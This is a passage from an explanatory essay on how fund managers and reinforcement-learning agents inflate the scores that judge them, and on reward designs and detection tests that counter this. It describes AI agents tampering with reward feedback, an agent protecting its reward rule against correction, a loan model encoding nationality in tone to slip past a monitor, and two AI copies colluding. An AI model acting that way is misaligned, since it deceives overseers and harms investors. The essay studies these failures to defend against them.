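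The gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down started at about 10 percentage points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. If the fund's stock recovered at this rate, a valuation 60 days later would still be about 11 cents too high, and the original shares would show a false gain of $112,000.

The share price of a large company would probably recover faster. The average market in the experiment had only 27 traders at the time of the bet, and most of the money at stake could only go to charity. Price changes also persisted in a second experiment, on 110 markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars, although prices seemed to recover faster there. In the main experiment, after a week, 33% of the movement had reversed in markets with an above-average number of traders, compared with 17% in the others. The reversal was 47% where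 another forecasting site covered the same question and 23% where none did, although this difference could more easily be due to chance.

A likely explanation is that people with no other source of information treat the price as evidence. In a 1998 experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, perhaps because experienced bettors had similar ideas about what the odds should be. If people do rely on prices when they have no other information, waiting gives the least protection with stocks that few analysts follow, whose prices are also among the easiest to move.

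Waiting also fails if the manager can trade again before the later valuation. Moving the valuation from 31 March to 7 April only gives the manager a new date on which to buy. The fund would have to ban the manager from trading for a period before the valuation. A five-day ban every quarter would stop the manager from responding to news on about 8% of trading days. In a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, a typical movement over those five days is about 4.5%, more than four times the 1% rise the ban is meant to prevent.

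### Deferred pay, clawback and pay on cash

Suppose the manager buys 20,000 shares just before the last close of the quarter and receives 20% of any gain. The table shows what the manager would be paid for that purchase alone under different rules.

| Rule | Gain or loss counted | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Last closing price | $202,000 gain | $40,400 |
| Average of the last day's 13 half-hourly prices | $13,700 gain | $2,700 |
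| Price a week later, if half the rise remains | $100,000 gain | $20,000 |
| Price after the whole rise has gone | $2,000 loss | None |
| Last closing price, with the bonus paid a year later | $202,000 gain | $40,400 |
| Last closing price, with repayment if the gain reverses | $202,000 gain, then $204,000 loss | $40,400, then repaid |
| Cash received when the fund sells the shares | $2,000 loss | None |

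Deferring the payment does not by itself remove the incentive to inflate the price. The manager waits a year but still receives $40,400, because the bonus depends on the same inflated price. To remove the incentive, the fund has to reduce the deferred bonus when later losses appear.

A clawback requires the manager to return a bonus that the fund has already paid. If the fund has a 70% chance of getting the money back, the purchase is still worth about $12,100 to the manager on average. Taking back only the original bonus can never make the purchase a bad bet, because at worst the manager gains nothing. To make it a bad bet at those odds, the fund would need to add a penalty of more than $17,300. If the fund instead holds the bonus back until the price has recovered, it doesn't have to collect the money from the manager.

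Both methods can also punish honest managers. A stock may fall after the quarter ends because of bad news nobody could have predicted, and the fund can't easily distinguish this from the reversal of an artificial rise. A manager who may lose pay through bad luck will probably want higher pay in return or take fewer worthwhile risks.

Paying the manager on realised cash avoids valuations, but the manager may have to wait years for the fund to sell. Luck also has a large effect on a single result. Suppose a manager's skill adds 2% a year to a $20 million holding with an annual volatility of 30%. Over five years, skill adds about $2 million, while chance typically moves the result by about $13 million in either direction. An AI agent that makes one decision each trading day would make about 1,260 decisions in those five years before receiving a single reward, so it would be hard for the agent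 to learn which of them helped.

A manager paid on cash gains also chooses when to sell. If one holding has gained $1 million and another has lost $1 million, a manager who gets 20% of cash gains can sell only the winner and collect $200,000, although the fund has made nothing overall. The fund can prevent this by paying the manager no bonus until investors have recovered all the money they put in, but then the manager waits even longer to be paid.

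Basing a bonus on cash does not prevent manipulation that itself produces cash. The trader who made $198,000 by lifting a settlement price would still earn a bonus on the full amount. Changing the manager's pay also has little effect if the main reward comes from new investors, as when private-equity firms use interim valuations to raise their next fund.

### New money can keep the price up

Funds can raise the prices of their own holdings without anyone trying to manipulate them. When investors put money into a fund, it often buys more of what it already owns. This raises prices and the fund's return, which attracts more investors. *Ponzi Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2024) calls the result a self-inflated return. These funds are not literally Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money.

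A study of 1,868 exchange-traded funds (ETFs) used daily holdings data from 2019 to 2024. One fund's positions were 20 times as large as the daily trading volume in the stocks it held. Each time the fund grew by 1% and bought proportionally more of each stock, its purchases equalled 20% of a day's volume. The fund's price quadrupled and later collapsed.

To separate price impact from good news, van der Beck and colleagues compared funds with large, hard-to-sell positions and funds with liquid ones. If inflows only reflected good news, they should be associated with higher returns in both groups. The relationship was strong only in the funds with hard-to-sell positions. About half of the initial impact reversed over the next 5 to 10 days, so averaging prices over one day would remove little of it.

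Investors did not seem to distinguish self-inflated returns from other returns, and put about the same amount of new money into a fund for each percentage point of either. A 10% return brought in new money worth about 2% of the fund's assets, half of it within 50 days. The response was stronger for actively managed funds.

At that rate, the fund in the original example would not keep inflating its own value for long. The 1% reported gain would bring in about $42,000, enough to buy 2,100 shares and raise the price by another 2 cents. But if money also came in for other reasons, the manager could buy another 20,000 shares before every quarterly valuation. The price would be $20.20 each time, and the $204,000 loss would not appear until the new money stopped. A clawback triggered by that loss could not recover anything before then.

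This delay can be long. Van der Beck and colleagues studied ETFs that had beaten the market by more than 50% over two years. Those that had attracted the most money through self-inflated returns later crashed, but on average not within the first year. A bonus deferred for only one year would often have been paid before the crash. The researchers propose that funds report a measure of illiquidity, based on the size of their positions relative to daily trading, to show investors how much a fund's own purchases could affect its returns. A designer could also use this measure to decide which managers should wait longest for their pay.

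## Taking the agent's influence out of the score

Averages, auctions and deferred pay make a score harder for an agent to inflate, but not impossible. Another approach is to stop the agent's influence from reaching the score at all. A bank or fund can have someone other than the agent do the valuation, and the designer of an AI agent can change what the agent maximises so that it no longer benefits from an inflated price.

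### Giving the valuation to someone else

Bank traders usually mark their own positions every day. In a process called independent price verification, a separate team, typically in finance or risk, then compares those marks with outside evidence such as dealers' quotes. The team can overrule the trader who earns the bonus, but normally does so only if a mark falls outside some tolerance. Suppose dealers quote between 95 and 99 for a bond, and the team accepts any mark in that range. A trader who holds $50 million of the bond can add $1 million to reported profit by moving the mark from 97 to 99. If the bond rarely trades, the team may also have to ask the trader which dealers to call.

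An outside appraiser is more independent, although the manager usually chooses and pays the appraiser. Jang and Kim found no sign of favouritism towards long-standing clients, and a fund's board could hire the appraiser itself, on a contract the manager cannot end. The appraiser's reliance on the manager for information is harder to fix. If a borrower's largest customer has just said it is leaving, the manager may hear about it weeks before it appears in the accounts. An honest appraiser who has only the accounts will value the loan too highly.

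In the United States, Rule 2a-5 governs who may determine a fund's fair values. The SEC adopted it in December 2020, and funds had to comply by September 2022. A staff guide, the SEC's *Good Faith Determinations of Fair Value*, explains that the board can do the job itself or appoint a "valuation designee", generally the fund's adviser (the firm that manages the fund). The designee must specify which of its staff are responsible for the valuations, report to the board at least once a year, and promptly disclose material errors. Whoever does the job must also test the valuation methods, although the rule doesn't prescribe particular tests or how often to run them. The law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts New Framework for Fund Valuation* adds that they must assess and manage risks, including material conflicts of interest.

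The adviser also has to keep valuation reasonably separate from portfolio management. According to *SEC modernizes framework for fund valuation practices*, a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, portfolio managers may take part because they often know the investments best, but they may not determine the values directly or "by exerting substantial influence".

The rule therefore separates the portfolio manager from the colleagues who set the mark, but they all work for a firm whose fees usually rise with NAV, and the manager can still supply most of the facts. The rule also does little about late buying, because a fund must value a listed stock at its market price if a reliable quotation is available. If someone noticed that the fund had pushed up a closing price, that price might not count as reliable.

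Under all these arrangements, the manager still benefits from a higher mark. Unlike an employer, the designer of an AI agent can choose what the agent tries to maximise.

### Judging the future by today's rule

One such design protects the rule that turns information into a score. A standard RL agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and whatever rule is in force at the time determines each one. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative, current-reward-function optimisation, in which the agent predicts the future but scores all of it by the rule in force now. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and θₜ the rule in force then. When the agent makes a decision at time k, it maximises the sum over later times of

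R(Sₜ; θₖ) instead of R(Sₜ; θₜ).

A standard agent that could persuade the board to lower the discount rate from 12% to 11% would gain about $236,000 on the three-year private loan, but an agent that values future outcomes using today's 12% rate would gain nothing from the change.

The rule may still change for other reasons, and the agent's later decisions will then follow the new one. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep the current rule, even when the designer wants to correct a mistake. In the game with rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user who would correct its settings and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues' other version of the agent plans as if the current rule would govern all its future actions. It has no reason to protect or change the rule, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

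Both versions assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A fund's valuation policy can violate this assumption. If a lower discount rate raises the published NAV and attracts investors, their money really changes the fund. The agent may then benefit from that money even when it values the loan by the old rule.

A bigger limitation is that late buying inflates the closing price without changing the rule, which still values each share at that price. For this problem, Everitt and colleagues discuss calculating the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has just bought 20,000 shares can work out why the price rose, so its estimate of the company's worth need not change. But the designer must be able to read that estimate correctly, and it may be hard to find in the internal state of a neural network.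 An agent trained only to predict closing prices may never form a separate estimate of what a company is worth.

### Learning what to value without steering the answer

In some systems the agent has to learn its reward function, for example by asking people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", choosing which parent to ask means choosing the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable. A manager who can choose between a generous appraiser and a strict one is in the same position.

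A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts that the agent cannot change. In symbols, if w stands for a way the world might be,

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | w) × P(w | history),

where the sum runs over every possible w. The agent's actions can help it find out which w is true, but they cannot change which reward function goes with each w.

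A weaker condition is that the agent's actions don't change the reward function it learns on average. Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example why this is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward. White and black remain equally likely to be the rewarded side, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

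An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope during the next hour can write its own. A proposed counterfactual remedy is to tell the agent to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope if we had never switched the agent on. It then gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea in a small grid world, where the counterfactual agent always treated the mother's answer as correct. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking them because it could count half of the banker's reward until it asked. It went for the money and expected a score of 4.9, but its score under the correct reward function was −0.1. The counterfactual agent went for the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9. Similarly, a manager who expects a low appraisal has a reason to postpone it.

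A board could apply the same principle by naming the appraiser before the manager buys anything. For a listed stock, it could score the manager using the price the stock would have had without the manager's trades.

The drawback is that the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that an agent can almost certainly rig a learning process that people can modify while it runs. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it in the counterfactual world. For example, suppose a fund's board improves its valuation method because the agent has bought an unusual asset. The agent would ignore the change, because the board would have had no reason to make it if the agent had bought nothing.

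### Rating one action while taking another

People who rate an agent's decisions can also be influenced, as the chatbots trained on user ratings showed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that might influence the rater from the action under review:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
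2. It carries out the first and submits the second for rating.
3. A supervisor rates the second action, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training adjusts the probability of the second action according to the rating.

Suppose an agent can either research a loan, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the supervisor, which deserves 0. Flattery adds 5 to the supervisor's next rating. With ordinary training, the supervisor rates flattery 5 and research 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that flatters half the time adds an average of 2.5 to the rating of either option. Research then averages 3.5 and flattery 2.5, so training favours research.

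Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the feedback, and the agent could move the blocks. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how much true reward it earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
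| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures are for policy-gradient versions of the methods. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval, and decoupling removed most of the tampering that remained. But the approval was unrealistically good because it came from a network that had already learned the task with access to the true rewards.

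The method works if tampering raises all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if an action raises only its own rating. This is likely in a market. If the agent buys stock A and its price rises, a supervisor who looks at recent prices may give "buy A" a higher rating than "buy B". The extra approval then differs between actions, so it no longer cancels out. The supervisor could rate each order before the agent places it, but earlier orders might already have moved the price.

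### Approving a plan before its results

Some ways of inflating a score take several steps. In one simulation, an agent is supposed to push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can block the camera with one box and then earn the reward twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so the agent learns to do it only because training credits earlier actions for later rewards.

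Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. At each step their agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still make long-term plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step helps. It has no incentive to set up a later opportunity to cheat.

They also tested the method on a language model that handled loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary RL, but not with MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example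 by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

The hidden messages returned when the researchers based approval on results. To rate a rewritten application, they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score. The model then learned to influence the copy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced the camera result, warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method is equivalent to ordinary RL.

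MONA would discourage a trading agent rewarded in cash from buying an asset to push up its price and then selling at a profit. The early purchases cost money, and MONA would not credit them with the profit from the later sale. A supervisor who saw that the purchases served only to raise the price would not approve them either.

But a late purchase can raise a closing price in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues (2025) say that their method does not prevent single-step cheating. If the immediate reward includes the closing price, the agent will still learn to buy late. The designer would have to leave the closing price out of the reward and rely on approval from someone who had not yet seen the price.

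The method can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. A fund using the method would likewise miss some profitable strategies that its supervisors could not understand. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the benefit for existing AI systems and recommended better monitoring first.

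### Holding the price fixed in the agent's objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, deal with influence on prices more directly. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. A market price is one of their examples, since deliberately moving it may be illegal. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

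score(a) = reward from action a, with the delicate part as it would have been under the default.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person would stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A trading agent with this kind of objective could respond to price changes that other people caused, but would gain nothing from moving prices itself.

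Farquhar and colleagues (2022) suggest three ways to set the default. Applied to a closing price, they give:

- **A fixed state.** The designer uses the price just before the agent's first order. This is simple, but it leaves out any genuine news that arrives before the close.
- **A rule for how the state normally changes.** The designer starts from the earlier price and adjusts it for the movement of similar stocks. This misses news about the company itself.
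- **A default policy.** The designer estimates what the closing price would have been if a trusted policy, such as not trading, had been in charge. This is the most accurate option in principle and the hardest to carry out.

The default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. An index of similar stocks would not meet this requirement if the agent also bought the stocks in the index.

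The method removes the agent's incentive to influence the price, but the agent's actions can still affect it. In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a large fund's orders will move prices even when the fund isn't trying to move them, so investors who join or leave the fund that day could still get a distorted price.

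### The price without the agent's trades

A designer can combine the last option with actual cash flows:

score = actual cash + shares held × estimated price without the agent's trades.

In the original fund example, this score values the shares at $20 even though the manager has pushed the price to $20.20. The purchase therefore lowers the score by $2,000, which is what the fund lost. The designer should count the cash actually paid, because valuing the purchase at $20 too would hide this loss and give the agent no reason to trade carefully.

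This score also reduces the gain from postponing the sale in the earlier example from $200,000 to $4,000. The price without the agent's trades is $20.20 whether the agent sells its 20,000 shares before the close or waits until the next morning. If it sells at $20, it has $400,000 in cash and 980,000 shares valued at $20.20, for a total of $20,196,000. If it waits, it has 1,000,000 shares valued at $20.20, for a total of $20,200,000.

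Contracts that settle on the closing price need the same correction. Otherwise, the agent would have the same incentive as the simulated manipulator with an outside holding. The fund can still publish its NAV at actual closing prices and use the corrected ones only to score the agent.

Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the agent's trades, so the designer has to estimate it. One way is to fit a model of price impact to past orders and subtract the predicted impact from the closing price. But a skilled agent buys when it expects a price to rise, so its purchases tend to coincide with rises it did not cause. A model fitted without correcting for this will overestimate the agent's impact.

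Randomly cancelling some of the agent's orders would solve that problem, much as Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets did in prediction markets, but it would need a lot of data. Suppose an order in the last half-hour raises the price by 0.1%. In a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, other causes typically move the price by about 0.55% in that half-hour. To get an estimate twice as large as its standard error, the designer would need about 250 closes with the order and 250 without it, or two years of trading.

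Effects that build up over several steps are even harder to separate out. A morning purchase may change other people's orders, which then affect the afternoon price. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) note that experiments alone generally cannot isolate effects along particular paths when there is more than one step. The designer also needs further assumptions or a simulator in which other traders respond to the agent's orders.

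### Exploiting errors in the impact model

An error in the estimated impact gives the agent a new way to raise its score. As before, let H be the number of shares the fund holds, q the number it buys, and L the true price impact of each share. If the model estimates the impact as M, then

change in score = (L − M)(H + q)q − Lq²/2.

If M equals L, only the real loss remains. If M is too low, the first term becomes positive and the agent can gain by buying. If M is too high, the agent can gain by selling, as the table shows for the original fund.

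| Estimated impact | Agent's order | Real result | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Buy 20,000 shares | $2,000 loss | +$202,000 |
| Exactly right | Buy 20,000 shares | $2,000 loss | −$2,000 |
| 10% too low | Buy 20,000 shares | $2,000 loss | +$18,400 |
| 10% too high | Sell 20,000 shares | $2,000 loss | +$17,600 |

In the last row, the sale lowers the price by 20 cents, but the model adds back 22 cents. The fund's remaining 980,000 shares are therefore valued at $20.02 each.

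A model with a 10% error still removes most of the original incentive. But if the model underestimates impact at all, some purchases will still raise the agent's score, because the false gain is roughly proportional to the size of the order and the real loss is proportional to its square. Being right on average doesn't help much, because if the model underestimates impact by 10% for half of the stocks and overestimates it by 10% for the rest, the agent can learn to buy the first group and sell the second. It could also exploit any influence the model leaves out, such as the social media posts in Byrd's experiment.

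If the agent's own orders supply the data for the model, the agent may be able to influence the model too. For example, it could trade patiently while the designer measures its impact, then aggressively just before a valuation.

A cautious designer could use a range of estimates of the agent's price impact and always apply the one that gives the agent the lowest score. If the true impact lies within the range, neither buying nor selling can produce a false gain. But legitimate trades would also score worse than they should. If the highest estimate is 20% above the true impact, buying 20,000 shares lowers the score by $42,800, although the fund loses only $2,000. The agent would then avoid adding to its large holdings, even when it had good reason to buy.

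### Keeping the reward for creating value

The main objection to these designs is that an agent with no influence over its score has no reason to create value. Suppose a fund holds a million shares of a company at $20 each. The fund's manager persuades the company to close its loss-making factory, and the stock rises to $22. If the fund scores the manager using the price the stock would have had if the manager had done nothing, the score leaves out the $2 million gain.

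This is a good argument against removing all influence, but a designer can remove some of the agent's effects on the price and keep others. In the simulation with recommended articles, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it fine to win loyalty through good service. Protecting preferences had no appreciable effect on how loyalty changed. A fund could likewise remove the direct effect of the agent's orders on the price but keep the effect of the agent's votes on the company's profits.

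The agent would also keep most of its reward for honest research. Suppose it discovers that a $20 stock is worth $22, and its purchases push the price to $20.20. That evening, the shares still count as $20 each in the score. When the company reports its earnings and the stock reaches $22, the agent gets credit for the full rise, because the price would have reached $22 without its trades. It loses only the reward for making the price more accurate before the earnings report.

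The two kinds of influence are harder to separate when the agent needs to buy shares to win a vote. If it had not traded, it would have had no votes and the factory would still be open. The designer therefore has to estimate what the price would be if the agent owned the same stake but had not pushed up the price by buying it. Other investors may notice the purchases, expect a campaign to close the factory, and bid up the stock. That rise reflects real value if the agent goes through with the campaign, but not if it sells to those investors and drops the campaign.

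One solution is to give no credit for the rise until profits improve. Another is to let a supervisor approve the plan to close the factory before the market reacts, as in MONA. The agent would then get its reward early, but only for improvements the supervisor could foresee. Rewards for any others would have to wait for the profits, with the same long delays as paying managers on realised cash.

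## Detecting manipulation and how it shifts once watched

Even when an agent's reward is carefully designed, someone has to check whether the agent is inflating its score. Regulators and researchers have used five main tests. For each test, the investigator should choose the dates, time window and comparison group before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough windows will find a suspicious pattern in one.

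### Reversal after the scoring date

The investigator looks for prices that rise just before the scoring date and fall back just after it.

A fund's total value can be misleading because it can rise on the last day of the quarter and fall the next day even when no single stock does both: one stock jumps, then a different one slumps. Duong (2008), in *Essays on Agency Conflicts in Mutual Funds*, avoids this by examining each stock separately. A stock counts only if it beats the S&P 500 in the last half-hour of the quarter and trails it the next day. For each fund, Duong adds up the half-hour gains of these stocks, weighted by their share of the portfolio, and subtracts the same figure for an average day of the quarter.

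The subtraction is necessary because many stocks fit the pattern by chance. If beating the index and then trailing it were two coin tosses, a quarter of all stocks would qualify every day. Honest trades can also cause a reversal at quarter-ends. A fund that receives new money on the last day and invests it before the close will push prices up temporarily.

An agent can pass the test by choosing assets whose prices recover slowly. In the experiment on the prediction market Manifold, for example, a next-day test would have missed most of the price difference.

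### Trading near the moment of measurement

An investigator with trading records can check how much the agent bought in the last minutes before the price that determines its reward was set. In an SEC case that Duong quotes, Schultz Investment ordered 80,750 shares of a security at 3:57 p.m. on 31 December 2003. The order made up 76% of the day's trading, and the price rose from $5.90 to $6.30.

Trading near the close is often innocent. Index funds, for example, trade then because closing prices determine the index they have to match. It is therefore better to compare the agent's trading at one close with its trading at other closes than with its trading at midday.

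An agent can also buy earlier, at a higher cost. Suppose the manager in the original fund example buys at 2 p.m., and half of the price rise fades by the close. To lift the close by 20 cents, the manager has to buy 40,000 shares and push the price to $20.40. The real loss rises from $2,000 to $8,000, but the original million shares still show a gain of $200,000. A manager can also postpone a sale, which requires no late orders.

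### Bunching at a threshold

If a bonus starts at a return of 2%, manipulation may leave too many results just above 2% and too few just below. Fees and dividends can produce similar bunching around zero, as they do in hedge fund and pension fund returns. A manager who has reached 2.1% might also sell risky stocks to protect the bonus, which would cause bunching without moving any price.

An agent that overshoots the threshold by varying amounts will leave no obvious bunching. The test also works badly when the threshold is a rank. Morningstar, for example, gives five stars to the top 10% of funds, so the share of funds with five stars stays the same however much funds inflate their returns.

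### Larger effects where the incentive is stronger

Kim (2020), in *Do Mutual Funds Manipulate Star Ratings?*, estimated each fund's rank just before the last trading day of the month. A higher rating attracts new money, so funds close to a rating cutoff have the most to gain from a good last day. Kim found that they earned 0.56 to 1.35 basis points more that day than funds far from a cutoff (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). They gave back part of the difference on the next trading day.

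Funds with a stronger incentive may differ from others in ways unrelated to manipulation. Kim checked for this using a change in June 2002, when Morningstar stopped ranking all American stock funds together and began ranking them within nine styles. Kim recalculated each fund's distance from the cutoffs using the wrong system for each period, and the effect disappeared. The two systems ranked funds similarly, with a correlation above 0.8, so a difference that reflected only good or bad performance should have remained.

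The investigator also has to know which funds have an incentive to pump. Duong found that the best fifth of funds pumped by 2 basis points more per quarter than those in the middle, and the worst fifth by about half a basis point more. Someone who used the worst funds as a comparison group, assuming they didn't pump, would therefore have underestimated pumping by the best.

An agent that runs several portfolios could hide the pattern by also inflating a few from which it gains nothing. It could also benefit from purchases by someone with no obvious incentive.

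### Marks compared with later sale prices

For a private asset, the investigator can wait for a sale and compare the price with the last mark. A lower price may mean the mark was inflated, but bad news may have arrived in between, or the seller may have needed cash quickly.

A manager who chooses which assets to sell also chooses which valuations are tested against a sale price. Suppose a fund marks ten loans at $10 million each, when five are worth $10.2 million and five are worth $9 million. If it sells only the better five, its marks will look slightly too low, even though the loans it keeps are overvalued by $5 million in total. An investigator could check by asking outsiders to bid on a random sample of the remaining loans.

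A sale price is also weak evidence of an asset's value when the same firm is on both sides of the sale. Madison Capital, an investment adviser, sold loans to funds it advised. It priced recently made loans at face value minus the part of the loan fee not yet counted as income, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). The SEC said Madison Capital kept doing so from March to May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Because the formula set the sale prices, they could not confirm that the formula was right.

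### The fall in pumping after 2001

Scrutiny of American funds grew quickly after Carhart and colleagues circulated a draft of their study in June 1999. Newspapers reported the findings the following January. In November 2000 the SEC announced that it had asked fund companies for trading records, and in June 2001 it brought its first fraud charges over portfolio pumping.

*The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds* (Duong and Meschke, 2008) found that pumping fell sharply after 2001. The version in Duong's dissertation uses 64,952 quarterly observations of funds from 1993 to 2006. Until 2001, pumping added about 9.6 basis points to the average fund's quarterly return and 21 to that of small-company funds. Funds held more than $2.3 trillion in 2001, so the average effect was about $2.2 billion. From 2002 to 2006, the average fund's pumping measure was no higher at quarter-ends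 than on ordinary days, and the effect for small-company funds was less than 2 basis points.

The effect on prices could also have shrunk if managers kept buying but other traders learned to expect it and sold to them. In that case, trading volume should have stayed high. Duong looked at the stocks that had most often risen and reversed at quarter-ends before 2002. Their unusual volume in the last half-hour fell, which suggests that managers were buying less. Part of that fall may not reflect a change in managers' behavior, since stocks chosen for an extreme record tend to look more ordinary afterwards.

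The end of the 1990s stock market boom did not explain the decline in pumping. American exchanges switched to decimal prices in 2001, which narrowed spreads and might have made prices harder to push up. But pumping had not decreased in 1997, when exchanges cut the smallest price step from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth.

Scrutiny is therefore the most likely cause, although all funds came under scrutiny at about the same time, so there was no unwatched group for comparison. The measure also counts only stocks that rise in the last half-hour and fall the next day, so it would have dropped just as far if managers had switched to a method it does not cover.

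### Purchases by other funds in the family

Most mutual funds belong to a family, a group of funds run by the same firm. *Portfolio pumping in mutual fund families* (Wang, 2024) found that managers of less successful funds bought stocks that their family's star funds already owned, and that the star funds' quarter-end returns were inflated after 2002. If another fund in the family buys the 20,000 shares in the original example, that fund takes the $2,000 loss and the star fund reports a $200,000 gain without placing an order.

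An earlier draft, *Portfolio Pumping in Mutual Fund Families* (Wang, 2017), describes the measurements. Star funds are those in the top fifth for performance over the previous 11 months. For each stock, Wang divided the quarter's net purchases by the family's other funds by trading volume, and gave more weight to stocks that made up more of the star funds' portfolios. Star funds whose stocks were heavily bought by the family's other funds showed no quarter-end inflation before 2002, but did afterward. Signs that funds were pumping their own holdings followed the opposite pattern.

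The managers who helped seem to have benefited. After allowing for performance, the fifth of managers who gave the most support received 1.8% more new money in the next quarter than the fifth who gave the least, or about $24 million. Managers who bought the stocks of other families' star funds received no such benefit. Wang suggests that families directed money to the helpers' funds, for example by advertising them more.

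This is the strongest evidence that manipulation shifted, because one form appeared as the other disappeared. But quarterly holdings cannot show whether a fund bought a stock in the first week of the quarter or the last minute. A fund family's analysts might also have recommended the same stocks to all its managers. That would explain the shared purchases, but not why the stocks' prices reversed sharply at quarter-ends.

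### Ordinary month-ends

Morningstar updates its ratings every month, so a manager near a cutoff can gain as much from a good last day in April as in March. Kim found that the extra return near cutoffs was larger at quarter-ends before June 2002. Afterwards it was larger at other month-ends and no longer significant at quarter-ends.

This is weaker evidence than Wang's that manipulation shifted. Morningstar changed its ratings at about the time scrutiny increased, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused the change, although a new rating method would not obviously make April more attractive than March. The effect is also tiny. One extra basis point in a day raises a fund's average annual return over three years by about a third of a basis point, which would rarely change its rating. But the average may include a few much larger cases. If one fund in 50 raised its value by 0.5% and the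 others did nothing, the average would be one basis point.

In trading records from 1999 to 2010, Hu and colleagues found that some managers postponed sales. Some may have switched to this method after the scrutiny began, but the records start too late to show whether managers used it less often before then.

### Funds run by teams

Patel and Sarkissian (2021), in *Portfolio Pumping and Managerial Structure*, studied 3,929 American stock funds from 1992 to 2015. After allowing for size, fees and other characteristics, they found that year-end inflation was 45% lower in team-run funds than in single-manager funds. It was 36% lower with two managers, 46% lower with three and 54% lower with four or more. Funds that switched from one manager to a team had year-end and quarter-end returns 50% to 65% lower than similar funds that kept a single manager.

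Teams may pump less than single managers because colleagues might notice the manipulation, and because each member has less to gain from it if they share the bonus. New money also responds less steeply to top performance when a team runs the fund, so teams have less reason to pump. This weaker response cannot be the whole explanation, because teams also pumped less among funds with average or poor records, where new money responded similarly to both types of fund.

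These results are evidence that teams deter manipulation rather than move it elsewhere, but they are not conclusive. Firms do not assign managers at random, and a firm that adds a second manager may tighten its controls at the same time. Teams might also inflate returns on dates the study did not examine, though Kim's results make this less likely, because the month-end effect near rating cutoffs also weakened as teams grew.

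Adding a second AI agent might not help in the same way. If two copies of a model share a reward, both gain from inflating it and neither gains from reporting the other.

### Why manipulation law depends on intent

Statistical tests are better at showing that manipulation happens than at showing who did it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 funds manipulate prices, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest funds. It will flag 40 manipulators and about 48 honest funds, so more than half of the flagged funds will be honest.

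Trading records narrow the search for manipulation, but honest and manipulative orders can look the same, so the law distinguishes them by intent. Patel and Sarkissian call the need to prove intent the biggest challenge in convicting a manager of pumping. According to Duong, the SEC's cases in 2001 relied on phone or written records.

A trained agent may leave no such records. If it learns from its reward to buy just before the close, nobody at the firm has to plan the purchases or write an email about them. The agent's network contains millions of numbers that make late purchases more likely, but no statement of what the purchases are for. Under an intent test, a firm may benefit from not looking closely, because the less its staff know about the agent's strategy, the harder it is to prove that they intended it.

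### Alternatives to an intent test

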